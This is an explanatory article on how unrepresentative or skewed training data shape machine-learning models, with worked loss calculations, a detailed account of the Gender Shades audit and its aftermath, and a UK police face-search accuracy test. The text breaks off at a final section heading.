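# Training data conservatism: how unrepresentative or ideologically skewed data shape what models do

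## How training data determine what a model does

Training data conservatism is the tendency of a machine-learning model to reproduce what was common in the data it learned from. The data may be texts, images or labelled examples, such as a medical record with a diagnosis attached. A model makes more errors on people and places that the data cover thinly, and it can repeat beliefs that were standard when the texts were written but that specialists have since abandoned. If one political camp or government supplied much of the text, the model's answers may lean toward that group's views.

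"Conservatism" here means tendencies that "reproduce and strengthen the status quo", as the sociologist Zajko (2020) puts it in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, not right-wing politics. In *machine learning is innately conservative*, the writer Doctorow (2020) took up the same idea from an essay by Molly Sauter and illustrated it with phone autocomplete. Once someone has started a message with "Hey darling", the phone suggests "darling" after the next "Hey", even if the new message announces a break-up. A model that learned from mostly left-leaning text and gives left-leaning answers is also conservative in this sense, and many language models that researchers have tested do lean left. The status quo that a model preserves is the one in its training data, which can differ from that of the society around it because the data may trail current practice by decades or overstate the views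 of people who write a lot.

### Fitting a model to examples

Machine learning assumes that new cases will resemble the recorded ones, as statistical prediction did long before computers. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used records of births and deaths from Breslau to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year. Halley could do this without a theory of why people die, because he only had to assume that the coming years would resemble the recorded ones.

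Machine learning finds the pattern automatically. The Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, sorted images into two classes. It took 400 light readings from an image, multiplied each by an adjustable number and added up the products. A positive total put the image in one class, and any other total put it in the other. After each wrong answer, the machine adjusted the numbers slightly, and if some set of numbers could sort all the images correctly, the mistakes eventually stopped. Today's neural networks have many layers of such sums and far more adjustable numbers, known as weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their training in similar terms, with an algorithm adjusting the weights to improve performance when the network makes mistakes.

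Training improves a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The developer chooses how to calculate the loss, and the algorithm looks for weights that make its average over the training examples as small as possible. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The procedure favours any pattern that lowers the average loss, and it has no way to distinguish a law of nature from a prejudice or an accident of who was photographed.

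### Pretraining and post-training

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, goes through this process at least twice. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is already in the text. The algorithm hides the next word, compares the model's prediction with the actual word and corrects the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly but does not yet work well as an assistant.

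In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, then reward some of its outputs and penalise others. The rewards may be based on the preferences of human raters or, for mathematics and computer code, on an automatic check of the answer. Some of the examples come from other models, as when developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

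A slant in a chatbot's answers may therefore come from the web pages used in pretraining, from how developers filter those pages beforehand, from the examples chosen for post-training or from the raters' tastes. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), pretraining data form the basis of a model's overall performance, while data on people's preferences do more to determine how well the model serves its users' interests.

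### Ways in which data can be skewed

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) distinguish seven sources of harm, some of which arise in the data and others in the design, testing or use of the model. They think "the data are biased", a common explanation for a model's bad behaviour, is too vague to be of much use. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one source can be useless against another.

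Under-representation means that the data hold too few examples of a group, place or language for the model to learn it as well as others. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used to train image classifiers. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it is markedly worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom when the picture comes from Pakistan or India. Such gaps rarely require deliberate exclusion. Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* that many large datasets are by-products of some other activity, collected without the care that goes into a statistical sample. Some people are more likely than others to end up in the records, and some events are more likely to be reported.

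A dataset can represent a population accurately and still contain too few examples of a small group for a model to work well for that group. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom 5% are pregnant. Even if the sample mirrors the population perfectly, the model will probably be less reliable for pregnant patients because it has fewer examples to learn from. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), makes the same point about any group that forms 5% of a population.

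Historical skew occurs when data accurately record past practice or belief and a model carries it forward. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. Suresh and Guttag consider whether an image search for "CEO" should therefore return 5% women. They use the case to show that even perfect measurement doesn't settle the question, because the objection is to the world the data describe. They also cite research on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it. Embeddings built from a given decade's texts reflect that decade's stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities. A medical textbook is a plainer example, because it can accurately record what doctors believed even if those beliefs about patients were wrong.

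Faulty labels are inaccurate records, usually made because the thing of interest was hard to observe and someone recorded something easier instead. For example, arrests are used to measure crime, although the police watch some neighbourhoods much more closely than others. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, measured its effect with data on 18,000 participants in an American health survey. They trained one model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, and another to predict diabetes as shown by either a diagnosis or a blood test, which the survey gave to everyone. Both models used age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. The model trained on diagnoses alone underestimated the risk for every group, and more records of the same kind would not have corrected this. The underestimate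 was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they have less access to doctors and so fewer chances of a diagnosis.

Opinion skew means that one view of a contested matter appears in the data far more often than competing views. Suresh and Guttag do not list it separately among their seven sources. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a widely cited critique of large language models, argues that huge collections of internet text over-represent dominant viewpoints. Opinion skew is harder to detect than the other kinds for two reasons. First, a contested question may have no correct answer against which to count errors, so a model can predict its corpus very well and still lean heavily to one side. Second, as Reuel and colleagues note, a dataset may be biased through its overall distribution even if each item in it is unobjectionable.

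### Average loss and small groups

The disadvantage of small groups follows from the arithmetic of training. If each example belongs to exactly one group, then

overall loss = sum over groups of (group share × group loss).

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) start from this identity in *Representation Matters*. To see its effect, suppose a developer must choose between two rules for classifying people from a majority and a minority, and the loss is the percentage of errors.

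| | Errors on majority | Errors on minority | Overall, 95/5 split | Overall, 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1% | 30% | 2.45% | 15.5% |
| Rule B | 3% | 5% | 3.1% | 4% |

At a split of 95 to 5, rule A has an overall loss of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%, and rule B has 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 5% = 3.1%. Training therefore selects rule A, even though it is wrong on 30% of minority examples. With equal shares, rule A's loss is 15.5% and rule B's is 4%, so training selects rule B, although only the mixture of examples has changed. The two rules tie when the minority's share is about 7.4%. Below that share, rule A's advantage of two percentage points in accuracy on the majority outweighs its disadvantage of 25 points on the minority.

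*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of work by students who are still learning English, shows mathematically that each group's influence on the weights at each training step is proportional to its share of the examples. High-scoring learners of English are a tiny fraction of the data, so other students' work largely determines where the model draws the line for a high score. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) calls this outcome representation disparity, meaning that the average loss is low but the loss for some small group is high. It also describes how the gap can widen. If people whom a system serves badly stop using it, their share of the next round of data falls, and their examples have even less influence on the next model.

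The two-rule example makes the questionable assumption that one rule must serve everybody. A flexible model that can tell the groups apart might combine rule A's 1% loss on the majority with rule B's 5% on the minority, for an overall loss of 1.2%, and training would favor that combination over either rule alone. Large neural networks are flexible, so the trade-off between groups is often less severe for them than the table suggests. The trade-off returns when a model's capacity is limited. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which image models made smaller by compression kept what they had learned about frequent features but lost accuracy on rare ones.

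Scarcity, on the other hand, affects flexible models too. Rolf and colleagues describe the expected loss on a group with the approximation

group loss ≈ σ² / nᵖ + τ² / Nᵠ + δ,

where n is the number of training examples from that group, N is the number from all groups together, and p and q are positive numbers that set how fast extra data help. The first term is what only the group's own examples can reduce. The second falls with any data at all, and the third, δ, is a floor that more data won't lower. Take 100,000 examples split 95 to 5, and let p be one half. The majority has 95,000 examples and the minority 5,000, which makes the first term about 4.4 times as large for the minority if σ is the same for both. How much harm this does depends on the second term. Where the groups resemble each other in the respects that matter, examples from one teach the model about the other, and a thin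 share may cost little.

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and give each minority example more weight in training. If a group forms 20% of the population but 5% of the data, a weight of four makes its influence on the average match its share of the population. Weighting adds no information, though, and a model that relies heavily on a few examples also learns their quirks. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting could help, but the dataset's composition affected performance most consistently. Their model also implies that if an extra example is equally informative in every group, the dataset with the lowest loss for the whole population contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. This is because the first few thousand examples from a group reduce the loss more than the last few thousand.

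### From 80% to 100%

Language models have their own version of majority rule. Suppose that 80% of the texts in a corpus continue a certain sentence in one way and 20% in another. The usual loss in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that really came next. If the model gives the common continuation probability q, its average loss on this sentence is

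−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.8. There the loss is about 0.50. A model that is almost certain of the common continuation, with q = 0.99, has a loss of about 0.93, because it pays heavily for the one text in five that goes the other way. On this count pretraining is scrupulous: the best predictor reproduces the split in the corpus and has nothing to gain from exaggerating it.

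The exaggeration can come afterwards, when a system turns probabilities into words. If it draws continuations at random according to their probabilities, about 80% of its answers follow the majority. If it always chooses the most likely continuation, all of them do, and the minority's version disappears from the output even though the model still assigns it a probability of 20%. The same would happen with a majority of only 51%. Many systems work between these extremes, using a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the 80% becomes about 94%. Suresh and Guttag describe the equivalent step for a program that assesses loan applications, where the model produces a score between 0 and 1 and somebody has to choose the cutoff between yes and no.

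So a chatbot that gives the same answer every time may have learned from a corpus that was nearly unanimous or from one that was almost evenly divided. The calculation is for a base model that fits its corpus well. Post-training can move the 80% in either direction, so a finished assistant's answers don't reliably show the make-up of its corpus.

### Three kinds of evidence

How, then, can anyone show that a behaviour comes from the data? Researchers rely on output audits, corpus studies and retraining experiments.

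In an output audit, people test a finished model without access to its training data. They give it photographs or questions for which they know the answers, and compare the errors across groups. An audit can establish that a disparity exists and how large it is on that test, which is often all an affected person needs to know, but it cannot establish the cause. The best-known audit, Gender Shades, found in 2018 that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender did far worse on dark-skinned women than on others. Suresh and Guttag, in their 2019 version, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues both name a shortage of such faces in the training data as the *likely* reason. They are right to be cautious, because the audit did not examine the training data. The experiments with compressed models show that an engineering decision can widen a disparity while the data stay the same. Auditors have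 methods for inferring from a model's behaviour what it was trained on, but Reuel and colleagues report that these are not yet robust.

A corpus study examines the training data themselves, often alongside the model's answers. It can establish whether the data are skewed, which researchers can only guess from an audit. Such studies are difficult because current text collections commonly run to tens of terabytes and because access is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows little about how most of the leading models are made. Even with full access, a match between corpus and model is only a correlation. A chatbot trained on a left-leaning corpus may lean left mostly because of the raters in post-training. The case that the corpus caused the slant is stronger when the model's slant varies from topic to topic in the same way as the corpus's.

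Researchers can test the effect of training data directly by training otherwise similar models on different data and comparing the results. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical cases in which retraining helps distinguish faults that look alike. In the first, a medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains it, and sees its performance for women improve. In the second, a colleague finds that a hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, adds many more women to the data, retrains it, and sees no change. The first model had too few examples of women who had heart attacks. The hiring model was trained on ratings by people who had marked women down, and the added examples had the same biased ratings.

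Because the experimenter controls what differs between the models, a result of this kind can support a causal claim, but it may not extend to leading systems. Developing such a system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so academic experiments use small models or train an existing model further on new texts, which is not the same as learning from those texts at the start. Statistical methods can estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an answer, but Reuel and colleagues describe a trade-off between their accuracy and the computation they require, and one promising method, TRAK, requires training a model several times on different parts of the data. An experiment on a small model can prove that a given skew in the data is enough to produce a behaviour. It takes a further inference to conclude that the skew produced that behaviour in a commercial chatbot,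 whose corpus nobody outside the company has examined.

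## Gender Shades: the 2018 audit of three gender classifiers

A gender classifier is a program that labels a photographed face male or female. By 2017 several technology companies were selling such programs to developers to build into their own software. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. All three made most of their errors on women with darker skin. Two of them misclassified about a third of these women as men, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

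Gender Shades audited only the classifiers' outputs, so it cannot show what caused their errors. People often cite it as proof that a model fails on groups that are scarce in its training data, but that explanation needs other evidence.

According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the project began by accident. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, was working on an art installation in which people steered coloured patterns on a wall by moving their heads. The commercial face-tracking software worked unreliably for darker-skinned users, so a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate the piece in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some didn't detect a face, and the others got her gender wrong.

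### Two existing benchmarks and a new one

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined who appeared in two existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers that developers use to measure a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released one of them, IJB-A, in 2015. It covered 500 public figures, and its makers had meant it to be geographically diverse. The other was Adience, a 2014 collection of photographs from Flickr for classifying gender and age.

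One of the two researchers assigned each person a skin type from a picture, using the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists use this scale to judge skin cancer risk, and it runs from type I, very pale skin that burns easily, to type VI, the darkest. Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. By this count, 79.6% of the people in IJB-A were lighter-skinned, as were 86.2% of the 2,194 people in Adience whose pictures were clear enough to label. IJB-A included 22 darker-skinned women, or 4.4% of the people in it.

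These are test sets, so their make-up does not show what data the companies trained on. In a master's thesis also called *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini (2017) suggests several reasons for the skew. A collection of public figures reflects who holds power, and in January 2017 women led 11 of 193 governments. Politicians from countries that attract little international coverage also have fewer pictures online. Face-detection software selected the photographs for Adience, so any darker faces it missed were left out. Errors in one program can therefore leave gaps in the data used for another.

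Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits on parliamentary websites. To include many women, they chose countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament. Rwanda ranked first in the world, and Senegal and South Africa were the next African countries on the list. Iceland, Finland and Sweden supplied most of the lighter-skinned faces. Women make up 44.6% of the resulting set and darker-skinned people 46.4%. Darker-skinned women, the smallest of the four groups by sex and skin type, still make up 21.3%.

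Gender Shades labelled skin type instead of race because people who share a racial label can look very different and because racial categories vary between countries. Three annotators labelled the new dataset, and a dermatologic surgeon decided the final skin types. Judging skin type from a photograph is imprecise. This is one reason the audit sorted the scale's six types into two broad groups, since an error of one step usually leaves a person in the same group. The scale is also skewed, as three of its types cover people others would see as white. The annotators labelled sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, using only two categories because the products offered only two.

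Buolamwini and Gebru tested three products in April and May 2017: Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. They included a Chinese product because earlier research had found that face-recognition systems from Western and East Asian developers tended to do better on faces from the developers' own populations. But their benchmark contains no Asian parliament, so they could not test whether Face++ had an advantage on East Asian faces.

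### The error rates

Buolamwini and Gebru found the following error rates for the four groups:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% hides a much higher rate for darker-skinned women. Its product misclassified about 94 of the benchmark's approximately 271 darker-skinned women, about 38 of 318 darker-skinned men, 21 of 296 lighter-skinned women and 1 of 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were a fifth of the people in the benchmark but accounted for 61% of the 154 errors.

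A less balanced benchmark would have concealed most of this. If IBM's error rates for the four groups stayed the same but the groups appeared in the proportions of IJB-A, the overall error would be

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%,

less than half the figure on the new benchmark. Companies and researchers commonly reported only such overall figures. Buolamwini and Gebru mention a face-recognition system whose developers reported 97.35% accuracy on a well-known set of celebrity photographs. By an earlier estimate, that set was 77.5% male and 83.5% white.

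Chance can't explain differences of this size. With 271 people in the group, the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% is about six percentage points either way. Error rates were even higher for women with type VI skin, the darkest on the scale. MIT News reports rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for two of the products, close to the 50% that random guessing would produce.

"Gender Shades" appears to have swapped the labels of two columns in its results, positive predictive value (precision) and true positive rate (recall). For women, precision is the share of faces labelled female that belong to women, and recall is the share of women whom the program labels female. IBM's product correctly labelled about 177 darker-skinned women and wrongly labelled about 38 darker-skinned men as female, so its precision was 177 / (177 + 38) = 82.3%, but the paper prints that figure as the true positive rate. The paper defines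 the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value. Because of the swap, its published error rate is therefore the share of each group that the product misclassified, which is how most readers have understood it. Buolamwini calculates errors this way in her thesis and gets similar numbers.

### Photographs from one parliament

The portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper and vary less in pose than those from the African ones. Since nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set sat in African parliaments, poor photographs could have made skin type appear to affect the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, whose portraits matched the European ones in resolution and were the most consistent in pose and lighting. Of its 437 members, 346 were darker-skinned and 91 were lighter-skinned.

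The pattern remained among the South African subjects. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, 0.5% of the darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned subjects. IBM's error rates were 33.1% for darker-skinned women, 5.7% for darker-skinned men, 1.6% for lighter-skinned men and zero for lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a product with a true error rate of 10% could classify them all correctly by luck, but even 10% would be far below the rates for darker-skinned women.

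The comparison removes differences between parliaments but not every difference between photographs. Default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better, so the same camera in the same room may record less detail in a dark face. Buolamwini and Gebru discuss this problem and conclude that image quality does not explain the gaps. Better evidence for their conclusion came the next year, when newer versions of the same products made far fewer errors on the same portraits.

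### How far the errors point to the training data

None of the three companies mentioned training data in its documentation or reported accuracy on an existing gender benchmark. It is plausible that darker-skinned women were scarce in the training data, as they were in other face collections.

Face++ had a slightly lower error rate for darker-skinned men (0.7%) than for lighter-skinned men (0.8%), even though one would expect a shortage of dark faces in its training data to raise errors for men too. Darker-skinned men may have been harder for it to classify without this showing in the error rates. If a program defaults to "male" in uncertain cases, it labels the men in those cases correctly and the women incorrectly. Face++ misclassified about 93 darker-skinned women as men and only about two darker-skinned men as women, which is the pattern such a default would produce.

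The tendency to label women as male could come from scarce data or from the cutoff score above which the company had the program answer "male". Raising the cutoff would have reduced the errors on women and increased those on men, with no change to the training data. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the companies for setting the cutoff themselves and giving customers no way to adjust it.

"Gender Shades" also cautions that skin colour itself may not explain the errors, because darker skin may be "highly correlated with facial geometries or gender display norms" that were less common in the training data. Gender display means the visible conventions by which people present themselves as men or women, such as hairstyle and jewellery. Buolamwini's thesis gives the example of a model that has learned to associate short hair with men and is then used on a population in which women customarily wear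 their hair short. This would still be a gap in the data, but adding many pictures of dark-skinned women with long hair would do little to correct the errors.

The thesis contains a more direct test that the 2018 paper left out. Buolamwini ran a fourth classifier, a freely available one that researchers had developed with the Adience collection. Unlike the commercial classifiers, this one has a known collection to compare with its errors. The table shows each group's share of Adience beside the classifier's error rate on the parliamentarians. The thesis used earlier skin-type labels by a single assistant, so its groups differ slightly from the paper's.

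| | Share of Adience | Misclassified parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 7.4% | 36.8% |
| Darker men | 6.4% | 27.3% |
| Lighter women | 44.6% | 31.3% |
| Lighter men | 41.6% | 0.3% |

Among men, the classifier had an error rate of 27.3% for those with darker skin, the smallest group in Adience, and 0.3% for those with lighter skin, who are common in it. But it also got nearly a third of lighter-skinned women wrong, a higher rate than for darker-skinned men, even though lighter-skinned women are the largest group. Buolamwini concludes that representation in the training data may not be the only factor. The cutoff may again have favoured "male". Or women in official portraits may dress and pose differently from women in Flickr snapshots, in which case Adience had plenty of women but few who looked like those in the portraits.

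This classifier was a basic research model, and the commercial products did much better on lighter-skinned women, so they may not share its faults. Its results still show that the number of examples from a group can be a poor predictor of how well a model performs on that group.

### The companies' new versions

On 19 December 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies, with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, returned to the three products to see what the publicity had changed. They repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered: Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition service to police forces, and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. They later expanded the work in Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Actionable Auditing,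 Revisited*. The results for darker-skinned women, and for everyone, were as follows:

| | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three original companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every product, but their rate had also fallen the most. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly. However, the re-test excluded faces that a product failed to detect, so its figures leave out detection failures, the first problem Buolamwini had encountered with her own photographs.

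The improvement is not strong evidence about the cause, because both companies changed more than their data. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News that the new model had "half a million images with balanced types" and also a different underlying neural network. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, started new collections with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Both companies emphasised the data in public, but outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from the new images and how much from the changes to the classifiers.

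The re-test rules out the possibility that the 2017 products made so many errors because the portraits of darker-skinned women contained too little information, since Microsoft later reduced its error rate on those portraits from 20.8% to 1.5%.

It is less certain that the audit prompted the repairs. Raji and Buolamwini contrast the companies named in the first study with Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name and whose 2018 results resembled the named companies' results from 2017. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. Puri said IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. If so, IBM started months before it received the results. Both IBM and Microsoft still referred to Gender Shades when they released their updates.

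It is also unclear whether the products had improved on faces in general or only on portraits like these. Raji and Buolamwini say the companies did not have the benchmark at the time, but the 2018 paper had described it in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it, and IBM tested its new model on a replica. A product tuned to official portraits might do worse on ordinary photographs. Raji and Buolamwini suggest testing on a second balanced set, which would show whether the improvement was general.

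### Amazon's objections

The results for Amazon started a public dispute in January 2019. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence for the company's cloud division, objected to tests "inconsistent with how the service is designed to be used", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019).

Wood's main complaint was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, but the public would take the results to be about facial recognition. Facial analysis assigns a face to a category such as male or female, while facial recognition decides whether two pictures show the same person. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the news coverage. The distinction is correct, and an error rate for gender can't be used to work out exactly how often a system will confuse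 two people. But a skewed collection of faces could cause errors in both tasks.

Researchers defended the study in an open letter. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division; and people from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Intel. According to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*, they accused Amazon's officials of having "misrepresented the technical details". Only tests of face recognition itself could show whether the problem extended beyond gender classification, and later in 2019 NIST found large racial differences in false matches.

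Amazon also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of its service. AWS, its cloud division, wrote in a blog post that it had made significant improvements in November 2018 and had then tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. VentureBeat reports that the company saw "no difference" in accuracy between ethnicities. Both results could be right, since Raji and Buolamwini had tested the service in August. Amazon's test also sorted people by ethnicity, and as Buolamwini and Gebru had argued, one ethnic label can cover many skin types. An average for each ethnic group might therefore miss a failure on the group's darkest-skinned women.

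The remaining objection concerned the confidence threshold. Some products give a confidence score with each answer, and a customer can ignore answers that score below a chosen level. Amazon complained that the paper did not make clear which level it had used. The choice can greatly change the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, counting only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% in their test, in which they counted every answer and took whichever label the program rated more likely.

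In her thesis, Buolamwini defends testing the products with their default settings, because a hurried developer may never change them. A high confidence threshold lowers the error rate by discarding low-confidence results. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore discard more of the darker-skinned women's pictures, so they would get fewer wrong answers but would more often get no answer.

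In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality in the United States, the companies went beyond technical repairs. IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until Congress passed a law. Raji and Buolamwini count these decisions among the developments that followed the audit, though the protests prompted them more directly.

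### Tests of newer models

Current vision-language models, which accept images together with text, can classify faces without having been built for that purpose, because a user can ask whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) audited several of these models with direct and single-choice questions about people in public image sets, and compared their performance by gender, skin tone, age and race. Disparities remained despite the models' general progress in understanding images. The images and questions differ from those used in 2018, so the results don't show whether the gap for darker-skinned women has widened or narrowed.

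Such comparisons are harder to interpret than a test on official portraits. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) altered parts of test pictures that had nothing to do with gender, for instance by blurring the background or masking an object. Even small changes affected the models' answers and the measured bias. If women more often appear in kitchens and men in offices, a difference in the answers may reflect the rooms rather than gender. The portraits in Gender Shades had similar poses and settings, so this was less of a problem.

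Some newer tests measure biases other than errors in gender classification. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) examined which positive and negative character traits vision-language models attribute to people of different gender, race, age and skin tone, and whether the wording of the question changes the result. It found the models "far from bias-free". A model could do badly on this test even if it labelled every face in the parliamentary benchmark correctly.

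## Police face search and the attempt to fix face recognition with balanced data

Face recognition, unlike gender classification, compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, usually someone who was not in the training data. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program computes a similarity score from the two lists. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

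UK police use face recognition to search the Police National Database. They compare an image of an unknown person, for example from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs of people held at police stations. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software, forces make around 25,000 such searches a month. A trained operator looks at the suggested faces, an investigating officer reviews any match, and police are supposed to treat the result as intelligence, never as evidence. A false positive harms someone in the database, who may be suspected of a crime committed by a stranger with a similar face.

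### The test of the police software

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the program that searches the database, which is made by Cognitec. The Home Office published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, in December 2025. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained another picture of the volunteer. In the other 3,914 it did not, so any match was a false positive.

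When the right person was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold, the program ranked that person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It was almost perfect for every group. Differences appeared in the searches for people who were not there:

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, white men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| False positives, white women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
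| False positives, Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| False positives, Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| False positives, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| False positives, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Right person found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Almost all of the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

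The differences between white volunteers and the other two groups are far too large to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and within the margin of error their rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The white rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false match. A claim like "a hundred times as often" is therefore based on very few events, and it also depends on the threshold. When the threshold is lowered from 0.8 to 0.7, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate falls from more than 100 to about 4, while the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 39.

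A high threshold removes the false positives but creates another disparity. At 0.9, the program found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. Whether a lower rate is a disadvantage depends on the purpose of the search, since a false negative helps an offender but hurts the family of a missing person.

The test differs from police work in ways that push the error rates in different directions. Its photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike a typical CCTV still. Its database was less than a hundredth the size of the police database, and each additional face adds another chance of a false match unless the software corrects for this. But Black women made up a sixth of the test database and about 1% of the arrests in the figures that the laboratory cites. The software tends to confuse people with others in their own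 demographic group. If custody photographs follow the pattern of arrests, the police database contains relatively few faces that the program would confuse with a Black woman's, so the gap in error rates between groups may be narrower there.

Whose faces police search for also affects who comes under suspicion. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women were 37% of the people the program wrongly ranked first. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match each group's share of arrests, that figure fell to 9% with the same software. After this reweighting, white men accounted for 69% of the searches but 29% of the wrongly suggested people, while Asian men accounted for 7% of the searches but 27% of the wrongly suggested people.

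### How police set the threshold

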